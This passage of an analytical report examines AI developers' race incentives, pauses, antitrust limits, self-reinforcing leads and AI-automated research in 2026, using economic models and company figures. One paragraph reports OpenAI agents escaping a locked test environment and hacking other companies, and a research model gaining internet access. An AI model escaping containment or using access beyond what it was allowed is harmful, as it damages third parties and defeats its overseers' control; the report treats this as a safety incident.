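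Under the formula, Alder loses 2.75 percent if it takes an extra month: 0.25 percent because its profits arrive later and 2.5 percent because its chance of winning falls. Because Alder causes only a third of the danger, its own delay achieves only a third of what a delay by all three developers would. Alder will therefore delay only if a month's delay by all three is worth at least three times 2.75 percent, or about 8.3 percent.

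A rule that slowed all three developers equally would leave their chances of winning unchanged, and each would benefit from the others' delay. They would then accept a one-month delay in exchange for a reduction of only 0.25 percent. The table breaks the two thresholds into their parts, in percent per month.

| | Common rule | Three racing developers |
|---|---|---|
| Profits arrive later | 0.25 | 0.25 |
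| Each developer ignores the benefit to the others | 0 | 0.50 |
| Rivals gain ground in the contest | 0 | 7.5 |
| Threshold | 0.25 | about 8.3 |

An 8.3 percent reduction in cumulative hazard lowers a 75 percent chance of catastrophe to about 73 percent. The racing developers turn down any month that would achieve less than that. Under the common rule, they would take 69 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6 percent.

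The 7.5 percent comes from an assumption, not a measurement of the AI market. Gan assumes that racing developers put half of their compute into research, then chooses the strength of the contest that would make them do so. The 7.5 percent is therefore what remains of the threshold after subtracting the other two parts. If the race carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75 percent, the whole threshold falls to 1.7 percent and the contest's part falls to about 1 percent. The developers in the model also choose one research share for the entire race, so, unlike Fudenberg and Koh's firms, they can't slow down in response to each other.

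The model also lets developers choose how to use their chips, but not how many to buy. Total compute doubles every six months regardless of their choices. Over 69 months it would grow nearly 3,000-fold, while the developers used 0.06 percent of it for research on capabilities and about 95 percent to serve customers. It's hard to see who would pay for that much computing if AI models were barely improving. The distinction between using and buying chips is still useful, because a company could slow its research a great deal without cutting its capital expenditure.

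In Gan's model, one developer's restraint lowers the risk of catastrophe, but that developer almost certainly loses the race. If Alder alone cuts its research to 0.06 percent of its compute, its two rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction the common rule would achieve. But Alder would finish about four years after its rivals, and by Gan's formula its chance of winning the prize would drop from 33 percent to about 1 percent.

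### When restraint can last

Most real pauses are temporary, and a firm that has slowed down can speed up again. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) allows for such temporary slowdowns. It assumes that safety research advances at a steady rate and that danger arises only when the leading model gets ahead of it. "Pacing" means advancing no faster than safety research.

In one of their examples, rescaled to yearly rates, progress at full speed raises a firm's own profit by 20 percent a year and lowers its rival's by 10 percent. Safety research can keep up with progress at up to half of full speed. Above that, the disaster rate is 9 percent a year. Alder earns $10 billion a year, is a year ahead of Birch, and discounts future profits at 30 percent a year.

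| Alder | Birch | Value of Alder's future profits |
|---|---|---|
| Races | Races | $34.5 billion |
| Paces for two years until Birch catches up, then races | Races | $34.0 billion |
| Paces from now on | Races until it catches up, then paces | $37.0 billion |

Alder would be better off if both firms ended up pacing, but it loses by slowing down if Birch never does. Each firm can keep the other pacing by threatening to race forever if the other speeds up. This can work without an agreement, as long as each firm believes the other would carry out its threat.

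Whether pacing can last depends on the disaster rate. In this example, racing is twice as fast as pacing, and each firm's profit grows by 10 percent a year when both race, 5 percentage points more than when both pace. If the disaster rate is below 5 percent, the firms prefer to race, so pacing can't last. Between 5 and 10 percent, either racing or pacing can be an equilibrium. Above 10 percent, always racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival kept racing.

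Greater danger makes restraint easier, but the firms in all of these models count only their own losses. A disaster rate of 4 percent a year may therefore be worth the risk for a company's shareholders but unacceptable for everyone else.

Secrecy makes pacing harder, because developers train and use models internally before they release them. If Birch starts racing in secret, it can build a lead before Alder notices. In this example, pacing lasts only if each firm's progress becomes visible within about ten months when the disaster rate is 6 percent, or within about six years when it is 9 percent. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay.

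### What developers did in 2026

Anthropic's safety policy had committed it since 2023 to pause training if its safeguards weren't ready for more capable models. In February, it dropped the commitments to do so unilaterally. Models of competition would predict this of a firm that expects no rival to follow if it pauses, but a firm that simply found the promise inconvenient would have done the same.

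OpenAI has paused model training several times. On July 21 it revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Sam Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On August 18 OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI explains that it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

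OpenAI made each of these pauses without waiting for its rivals, so competition doesn't rule out stopping for a week or two. But a company whose models are breaking out of their test environments has good reason to stop regardless of what its rivals do, so the pauses are weaker evidence that OpenAI would slow down to reduce a danger that all developers share.

Employees of AI companies asked the US government for help in "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter published on July 28 and covered in Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). The signers, who included senior executives, wanted the government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They requested the means to slow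 down if necessary, which is easier to support than a call to slow down now.

Amodei went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that developers must slow the rate at which their models improve, because AI has begun to speed up AI research and because the OpenAI incident could have been catastrophic with more capable agents. He thinks that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

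1. Each developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access that its employees have.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support for pacing.

The chip maker Nvidia and five developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. Each company promised internal safety controls, a team to check that they work, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. As Gan points out, the accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and doesn't address the pace of development. Gan's model therefore predicts that it won't slow the race. If the accord led every developer to raise its safety research from 5 to 25 percent of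 its compute, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent, but faster racing would cancel part of the benefit.

The auditors could still matter for the reason Fudenberg and Koh give. A developer might be more willing to slow down if an auditor could confirm that its rivals had slowed down too. But developers would need to see the findings about each other, and the accord doesn't require anyone to publish them.

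Amodei proposed a law at the end of November, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists its five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, limits on the use of AI to improve AI, and pacing of the frontier. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) describes two steps Anthropic took on its own. The company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, a wait the proposed law would lengthen to 60 to 90 days. It has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

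The six-week delay is the best evidence so far that a leading developer can slow down by choice, since no accident at Anthropic forced it. It is also the first real test of whether others will follow. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports a "chilly reception" for the proposals outside Anthropic, but this was only a day after the proposals appeared.

### What a pause costs, and who saves money

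A developer that pauses briefly should lose some customers, and Zhang and colleagues' figures from the OpenRouter marketplace allow a rough estimate of how many. The table applies their yearly rates of lost market share to pauses of various lengths. It assumes that a pause delays the developer's releases by its full length, so the estimates are closer to upper limits for a pause in training.

| Length of pause | Share lost if one developer pauses | Share lost if all closed-model developers pause |
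|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 8% | 2% |
| 6 weeks | 21% | 6% |
| 60 days | 29% | 8% |
| 90 days | 40% | 12% |

A firm could bear a loss of 8 percent, but a loss of 40 percent would frighten any board. This fits Anthropic's decision to adopt a 14-day delay alone and ask for a law before going to 60 or 90 days. The real losses are probably smaller, because customers with long contracts switch more slowly than OpenRouter's do. OpenAI was still close to the top of the rankings in early December, despite all its pauses. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading after Amodei's announcement. They had fallen below their offering price the week before, so the rise may have been partly a recovery, but investors evidently didn't think the delay would ruin the company.

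If a law required developers to wait before using a model for research, a cautious firm would lose less ground to domestic rivals, but the law wouldn't bind Chinese ones. By Raschka's measure, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was only about two months behind the closed frontier at its release, which is as long as the shortest wait Amodei proposes. The longer estimates of the open-weight lag would leave more room for a wait. Developers could also still sell the model while they waited.

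The pauses have probably affected the timing of training much more than developers' spending. Anthropic has moved a training run to January rather than canceling it, and its contract with Microsoft requires it to pay for computing even if it doesn't use it. Chips that aren't training a model can serve customers, which gives their owners a strong reason not to leave them idle. If equipment lasts six years, leaving $60 billion of it idle for six weeks would waste over $1 billion in depreciation. The four largest spenders' budgets for 2026 also barely changed between July and October, although OpenAI paused several times in those months. This is weak evidence, because an 11-day pause is too short to make a company redesign its data center program.

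A slowdown lasting years could cut spending because developers would pay for fewer training runs. But each model would stay near the frontier for longer, which could make each run more profitable and might encourage developers to make the runs larger. Nobody has tried such a slowdown, so the size of either effect is a guess.

A firm that would prefer to develop AI more slowly therefore wouldn't necessarily prefer to spend less. When executives say that competition prevents caution, they give little support to Premise 4, that spending climbs even among firms that would prefer to spend less. They are mostly talking about the speed of research, and Amodei hasn't suggested that Anthropic has too many chips.

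### Whether competition law stands in the way

US competition law makes it risky for developers to agree on a pause. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as automatically illegal, and judge most others by weighing their benefits for competition against their harms, according to Lawfare, which describes a coordinated pause as a hard case.

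Agreeing to slow down is hard because a pause for safety can look like a cartel from the outside. Like a pause, a cartel in Zhang and colleagues' simulated race would release models less often than competing developers do. Whatever their motives, developers that agreed to slow down would save money and keep selling their old models for longer. Good intentions may not help them in court. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an argument by an engineers' association that it had to forbid competitive bidding because price competition would lead to unsafe structures.

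The uncertainty may also deter useful cooperation. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that the risk of an antitrust investigation could discourage developers from testing models together or sharing safety information, even when this would clearly be beneficial. After Anthropic raised the idea of a coordinated and verified pause in 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warned that antitrust law might prevent it. Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support". A law firm cited by Gan says that even the White House accord, under which the companies will meet regularly to set standards, may raise antitrust concerns.

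Firms face less antitrust risk when they set safety standards together than when they agree to slow down. Gan notes that under US Department of Justice guidance, the benefits of qualifying research ventures and standard-setting bodies are weighed against their harms. Gan would also treat limits on the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, but doesn't claim that exempting such limits from antitrust law would be harmless.

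However, Section 1 applies only to agreements. A developer that decides on its own to slow down hasn't agreed to anything, and it can speed up again if its rivals don't follow. This is how restraint works in both of Fudenberg and Koh's papers, where the firms watch each other and respond. The law is therefore a serious obstacle to a private pact but much less of one to a step like the one Anthropic took in November. A statutory speed limit would avoid the problem altogether, since developers would be obeying the law instead of making a deal.

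### Whether "forced" is the right word

Critics reply that nobody forces a company to race. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also pointed to promises Anthropic had dropped in February. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the physicist Max Tegmark, as The Next Web reported. A month earlier, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio had made a similar point to individuals in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026).

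The models don't address this objection because they assume the firms are already in the race. They show that a developer may lose profit if it slows down while its rivals don't. That is a strong incentive to keep racing, but a company can choose to accept the loss, just as a researcher can choose to give up a very good salary.

Other critics doubt that Anthropic is sincere. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece, argues that Amodei's fears are convenient for a company that wants its competitors regulated. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. The charge has some merit, because audits and risk assessments cost large and small developers much the same, which makes them a greater burden for small ones. But a long wait before using a much stronger model for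 research would first constrain whichever company has the strongest model, currently Anthropic. Amodei could be right about the danger and also stand to gain from the rules, so his motives don't settle whether the rules are good.

Amodei answers the first group of critics that staying in the race lets Anthropic improve it, which he calls a "Race to the Top". For example, he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, but admits that being ahead accelerates the whole field.

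In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two racing developers and 75 percent with three. If all three then raised their safety research from 5 to 25 percent of their compute, the chance would fall to 54 percent. So a third developer that joined the race to make it safer would have to do five times as much safety research, and persuade the other two to do the same, just to roughly cancel out the risk it added by joining. The exact numbers come from an assumed scenario and deserve little trust. The comparison also fails if another company would have become the third developer anyway, which is roughly what Anthropic's defenders believe.

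## When a lead widens by itself

A developer that falls a few weeks behind loses some customers. It would lose far more if the gap then kept growing just because the leader was ahead. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organization RAND, gives an exact test for this kind of lead. The test is whether the remaining gap would grow or shrink if the leader lost every outside advantage.

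### Three gaps and three loops

Sytsma's model has a leader and a follower with three gaps between them. The quality gap is how much better the leader's AI is. The deployment gap is how much more work the leader gets its AI to do. The hardware gap is how much more equipment the leader has to run it on. Each gap tends to close as the follower copies methods, adopts AI and builds data centers, but three loops can push the other way:

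1. Better AI speeds up AI research, which makes the AI better still.
2. Using the AI produces experience that improves it, and better AI gets more use.
3. Better and more widely used AI raises income, income buys hardware, and hardware allows more use.

In the model, the leader's head start lasts between three months and two years and then fades. Whether the gap grows after that depends on the strength of the loops, regardless of the size of the head start. If the gap grows, Sytsma calls the result a "decisive economic advantage".

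The second loop is the easiest to work through. The model measures gaps in logarithms, so a gap of 0.1 means that the leader is about 10 percent ahead and a gap of 0.7 means that it is about twice as good. With plenty of hardware and no outside advantage, the gaps change each year as follows:

change in quality gap = β × deployment gap − a × quality gap

change in deployment gap = ρ × quality gap − b × deployment gap

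Here β is how strongly use improves quality, ρ is how strongly quality increases use, and a and b are the rates at which the two gaps would close if there were no loop. If the first loop is absent, the lead widens by itself when

β × ρ > a × b

For a lead to widen by itself, the product of the two feedback strengths, βρ, must exceed the product of the two closing rates, ab. A steady quality gap of 1 supports a deployment gap of ρ/b, which in turn supports a quality gap of (β/a) × (ρ/b). If that is more than 1, the quality gap ends up larger than it started.

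Two of Sytsma's illustrative cases fall on opposite sides of the line.

| | "Development flywheel" | "Scaling wall" |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback strengths, β and ρ | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.05 and 0.1 |
| Their product | 0.81 | 0.005 |
| Closing rates, a and b | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| Their product | 0.04 | 0.0625 |
| What happens to the gap | Doubles every year | Shrinks by about 16% a year |

Because the gaps are logarithms, a gap that doubles every year squares the ratio between leader and follower every year. A leader that starts 10 percent ahead in both quality and deployment is 21 percent ahead after one year. Its AI is more than twice as good as the follower's after three years and more than 20 times as good after five.

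The condition multiplies the two strengths, so neither half of the loop is enough on its own. If users supplied excellent training data but customers ignored quality when choosing a product, ρ would be zero and the lead would close however large β was.

### When hardware is scarce

A lead that doubles every year soon needs more chips than the leader has. Use can then grow only as fast as hardware does, and the third loop takes over from the second. If investment responds quickly to income, the condition for a widening lead becomes

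β × μ > a × (c − μ)

where μ is how strongly a lead in income speeds up the growth of the hardware gap, and c is the rate at which the hardware gap would otherwise close. The table applies this to the flywheel case, with c at 0.2.

| Hardware | What happens to the lead |
|---|---|
| Plentiful | Doubles every year |
| Scarce, and income buys a lot of it (μ = 0.1) | Grows by 17% a year |
| Scarce, and income buys little of it (μ = 0.01) | Shrinks by about 10% a year |

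A shortage can therefore stop a lead from growing explosively. It can also entrench the lead, more slowly, if the leader spends its extra income on chips that the follower can't afford.

The dividing line in this example is a μ of about 0.036. Sytsma's range for μ represents economies that spend between 0.3 and 10 percent of their GDP on AI infrastructure each year, so the line is at roughly 3.6 percent. The world's data-center spending in 2026 is a little over $1 trillion, or about 1 percent of world GDP. On that rough comparison, a hardware shortage today would do more to close gaps than to entrench them.

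### What the simulations depend on

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, with random values from wide ranges. In 39 to 62 percent of them, depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment, the leader ended with at least 100 times the follower's income. In another 20 to 24 percent, the conditions favored a closing gap. In the rest, the conditions favored a widening gap, but it widened so slowly that the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer after 20 years.

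The first loop, in which a quality gap feeds its own growth, accounted for 1,942 of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap. The hardware loop accounted for 80 and the second loop for two. A shorter summary, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, puts the median time to a hundredfold gap at about 10 years with the first loop and 14.5 years without it.

The first loop also makes it harder for a follower to respond effectively. In one test, the follower acted once the leader's income was five times its own. Sytsma's strongest package of measures against the leader's chips, investment and research then prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 percent of the cases without the first loop, but in only 12 percent of those with it.

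These percentages reflect the assumed ranges more than they reflect AI. The number for the first loop, the net effect of a quality gap on its own growth, could be anything from −0.30 to 0.50, with every value equally likely. In this model any positive value makes the lead widen, whatever the other numbers are. Five-eighths of the range is positive, so about 62 percent of the runs were certain to diverge. If the range had ended at 0.10, the figure would have been 25 percent. Nobody has measured the feedbacks in the second loop either, so Sytsma lets each of them vary from 0 to 1.

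The runs without the first loop are more informative. Roughly 44 percent of them still met the conditions for a widening gap, but only about 5 percent reached a hundredfold gap.

The upper limit of 0.50 comes from a 2025 paper by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson on automated AI research. Sytsma takes from it that software progress runs at about 1.4 log points a year and that automation might make it four times as fast. The calculation then counts half of this progress as quality and assumes that a quarter of the gain stays with the leader:

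0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 = 0.53

The result depends heavily on the assumption that a quarter of the gain stays with the leader, and that share is in dispute. The model also treats 0.50 as a growth rate in proportion to the existing lead, whereas the calculation gives the number of log points that the leader would add to its lead each year. The two agree only when the leader's AI is already about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. For a lead of 10 percent, the model's loop adds only about 0.05 log points in a year instead of 0.50.

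### From economies to companies

The leader and follower in Sytsma's model are economic blocs, and the model assumes that AI can do any work a person can. Applying the model to AI developers is an inference, and the differences between companies and economies mostly weaken the loops.

For example, a rival with little income can still buy hardware with investors' money. At the end of 2023, OpenAI had far more revenue than Anthropic, so the third loop should have helped it pull away. But Todd finds in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. Todd does think revenue pays for compute, which brings in more revenue. But the company that gains most from this may be the one growing fastest, even if it started behind.

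Gaps between companies also seem to close faster than in Sytsma's simulations, where the quality gap closes at a rate of at most 0.30 a year. Zhang and colleagues put the rate for developers' leads at 0.5 to 0.7. Their estimate already includes the effect of any loops, so the forces that close the gap may be stronger still. If both closing rates were 0.6, the product of the feedback strengths in the second loop would have to exceed 0.36 for a lead to widen by itself, instead of 0.04 as in the flywheel case. That looks unlikely, because the link between a developer's number of users and the quality of its models has so far been weak.

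The first loop is harder to dismiss, because developers reported big changes in their own research during 2026.

### How much AI research AI does

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures for the public to follow. The first is how much AI research is done by AI. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains the method. Anthropic compiled about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records for July and grouped them by type. Claude investigated how people carried out each type of task, and a separate Claude model graded AI's part in it on a scale from no AI to full autonomy.

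By August, Claude led 26 percent of the work, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means that AI can do most of a task from a high-level prompt while people supervise. It is the level just below full autonomy, which none of the work reached.

Having a Claude model grade Claude's work is an obvious weakness. The share of work done by AI also doesn't measure the speed of research. A company gains little by handing a quarter of its tasks to AI if those tasks never held up the rest. Code output has a similar problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

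By mid-August, AI agents at OpenAI were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). Researchers were running more experiments than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, though they also had more compute. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote, and more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

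EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarizes another set of results, which OpenAI published in November. Agents' success rate without help ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models. The table compares the changes over time at both companies.

| Measure | Early 2026 | Latest |
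|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: research and development led by Claude | under 1% (February) | 26% (August) |
| OpenAI: tasks of 2–4 hours that agents finish without help | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| OpenAI: tasks of 4–8 hours that agents finish without help | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |

OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the increases don't isolate better models.

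METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, placed staff inside Anthropic for eleven weeks to try to measure how fast the company's models are improving. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on an index of many benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, though it wouldn't be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

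METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current speed-up. If the pace has doubled, Anthropic would still be moving 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's contribution. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence for AI's share. One reason is that Anthropic could remove confidential material, and it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Outsiders therefore have to rely on METR's judgment more than they would like.

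AI also remains much weaker at some parts of research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's broader tests of public models two weeks later. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If choosing what to work on depends on this kind of judgment, human researchers could remain a bottleneck even after AI does nearly all of the coding.

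### When progress runs away

Doubling the pace of research is a one-time gain unless faster research keeps speeding up research. Eth and Davidson set out the condition for this continued acceleration. Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much research. But the AI finds the easy improvements first, so each further one takes more work.

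Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles once. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. The table shows how many months each doubling of software efficiency takes if the first takes a year.

| r | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 24 | 48 | 96 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 12 | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 |

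Eth and Davidson concluded from past data on software progress that the feedback could be strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of research.

Runaway progress could widen the leader's advantage in quality even if its lead in time stayed the same. Suppose r is 2, and the developer Birch follows the same path as its rival Alder, three months later. After six months, Alder's software is 18 percent more efficient than Birch's. After 30 months it is 62 percent more efficient, although Birch is still only three months behind. Customers compare quality, so the same three-month lead would be worth more to Alder than before.

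### Experiments need chips too

The main objection is that research takes more than labor. Researchers have to test their ideas by training models, and an unlimited supply of AI researchers would still have to share the same chips. A simple way to include this is

research effort = √(labor × compute)

With compute fixed, four times as much labor then produces only twice as much research. Runaway progress would require r > 2 instead of r > 1, and even in the bottom row of the table, each doubling would take 12 months.

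In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses the same formula to work backwards from METR's finding. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study. Better models come from better methods and from more training compute. If only the methods are improving faster, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Labor must then grow by the square of that, or four to nine times. Because a faster pace also uses up the easy ideas sooner, Cotra's best guess is about ten times. She writes that if such gains keep compounding, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

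Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, close to Cotra's guess. But METR (2026) had concluded in May that an earlier staff survey at Anthropic was weak evidence, partly because the survey was small and people are bad at answering such questions.

OpenAI's November survey suggests a much smaller gain. The median researcher would give up 30 percent of the team's compute, or 40 percent of its staff, to keep the best coding agents. By the square-root formula, the compute answer implies that agents multiply labor by 1/0.7, or about 1.4, and the staff answer implies 1/0.6, or about 1.7. Both numbers would be too low if the researchers imagined falling back on slightly older agents instead of none. That is unlikely to explain the whole gap between these numbers and ten, but surveys are poor evidence for either a large gain or a small one.

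Compute could also put a hard limit on how much AI speeds up research. Suppose a project takes 60 days of thinking and coding and 40 days of waiting for experiments. If AI makes the thinking and coding ten times as fast, the project takes 46 days instead of 100, so it goes a little more than twice as fast. But however fast that part gets, the project still takes at least 40 days, so the speedup can't exceed 2.5 times, and a measured doubling could already be close to the limit.

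Davidson accepts this in *Updates from METR report* (2026). He argues that the doubling rules out the strongest bottleneck views, under which compute would already have blocked such a gain, but not a bottleneck that appears a bit later, which he always found more plausible. METR's report persuaded him that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had expected. It only moderately raised his estimate of the chance that progress will keep accelerating after that in an intelligence explosion, which he still calls "far from inevitable".

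One reply to the objection is that with better methods, experiments need less compute, so the same chips can run more of them. Researchers can also choose their experiments more carefully, or test ideas on small models first. But Davidson notes that some improvements may work only at large scale, so developers would need bigger training runs to find them. Khatri and colleagues' results on reinforcement learning also suggest that small runs can mislead.

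The direct evidence on bottlenecks is mixed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasizes that METR observed no bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration, but adds that Anthropic redacted the analysis of them. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important. In August, new security rules reduced the number of chips that researchers were using for reinforcement learning on OpenAI's most advanced model by 59 percent in a week. Work on other models took up about 85 percent of the freed capacity. Researchers evidently had other experiments ready to run, as one would expect if chips were scarcer than ideas.

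A compute bottleneck would make runaway progress less likely, but it could still push spending up. Under the square-root formula, ten times as much research labor makes an extra chip about three times as useful for research. As AI gets better at research, a developer therefore gains more from buying research chips, whether or not anyone's lead is growing.

### Whether the gain stays with the leader

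Faster research widens a lead only if it speeds up the leader more than its rivals. Sytsma assumes that only the leader has automated research. If automation doubles the leader's software progress and leaves the follower's unchanged, it adds about 0.18 log points to the lead each year under the same formula. If it also makes the follower's progress 1.8 times as fast, it adds only 0.035. OpenAI and Anthropic both report that agents now do much of their research work, so the second case is closer to the present.

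Much of the benefit reaches rivals through ordinary business. Developers sell their models, which other companies can use to write research code, and employees who change jobs spread the methods. METR found that Anthropic has sped up by a factor of 1.9, compared with 1.4 when it includes every developer's models, but this doesn't clearly show that Anthropic's lead is growing. Bot Mutiny reports that, according to METR, the difference could also arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

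A developer keeps some of the benefit to itself because it can use its newest model for research before anyone else can buy it. Mowshowitz points out that the speed-up at Anthropic is much clearer when the data include unreleased models. From public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump and no lasting change of pace. Secrecy also helps a developer keep the benefit. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers", so it evidently thinks its rivals don't yet have all of its methods.

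The cost of agents also keeps some rivals out. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. A small laboratory can't match that, but Google and Meta can. This helps the richest companies as a group more than it helps the leader among them.

The record of public models fits that pattern. The gaps between the top developers mostly closed during the year in which Anthropic's progress doubled in speed, as Claude Fable 5's shrinking lead and Google's recovery show. If the first loop were already strong enough to make leads self-reinforcing, those gaps should have widened.

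The gap between these developers and open-weight models may be widening, though. Epoch AI's estimate of the lag has risen from three months to four. If progress across all developers is now 1.4 times as fast, a four-month lag represents as much improvement as 5.6 months did before, nearly twice the earlier gap. Both the lag and the speedup are rough estimates, and a one-month difference could be noise.

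The shrinking leads that Zhang and colleagues measured are also evidence against a self-reinforcing lead, but weaker evidence than they seem. The data begin in early 2024, so they partly describe a time when AI did little research, and they can't show what developers have but haven't released. In Sytsma's model, a lead can shrink for years and then start to widen if the loops grow stronger. The measurements from 2026 give some reason to think that the first loop is getting stronger.

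A developer might reasonably spend more in case leads soon become permanent. Suppose Alder thinks there is a 10 percent chance of this, and that a permanent lead would be worth $5 trillion. Spending another $100 billion would raise its chance of being ahead when that happens from 30 to 60 percent. The extra spending is then worth 0.1 × 0.3 × $5 trillion, or $150 billion, which is more than it costs. If the chance of permanent leads is only 5 percent, the same spending is worth $75 billion, which is less than it costs. No published measurement is precise enough to show which probability is right.

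## Customer demand, borrowing and the limits to spending

Cloud companies say they are building more computing capacity because customers want more than anyone can supply. This is a simpler explanation for their budgets than a race to be first. If it were the whole explanation, spending could have doubled even if no lead in AI ever lasted.

### Orders and shortages

A cloud company's backlog is the value of signed customer contracts for services it hasn't delivered yet. At the end of September, the three largest cloud companies had a combined backlog of $1.8 trillion, about three times their planned capital expenditure for 2026. The backlog and revenue figures in the table come from *AWS vs Azure vs Google Cloud* (Sean, 2026).

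| | Amazon | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backlog, $ billion | about 578 | 677 | 561 |
| When it falls due | 6.1 years left on average | 2.3 years on average | just over 55% within two years |
| Growth in cloud revenue over a year | 39% | 48% | 103% |
| Growth in the whole company's capital expenditure | 118% | 30% | 114% |

Microsoft's backlog covers all its products for businesses, including office software, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others.

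Google's existing orders would require it to expand even if it never signed another contract. It has to deliver about $308 billion of services within two years, or $154 billion a year, while its cloud business currently brings in about $123 billion a year. In October, Amazon said that customers were taking new capacity almost as fast as it could install it, Google said it was supply constrained, and Microsoft said it was waiting for late deliveries.

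Cloud sales are still smaller than capital spending. Customers worldwide spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter, according to *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off* (Haranas, 2026). The combined capital expenditure of Amazon, Microsoft and Google was slightly higher that quarter, though some of it paid for warehouses and for computing that they use themselves.

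Backlogs can also overstate demand. A customer that expects a shortage may order early, or order from two suppliers and use whichever delivers first. Binding contracts limit this, because the customer has to pay both suppliers.

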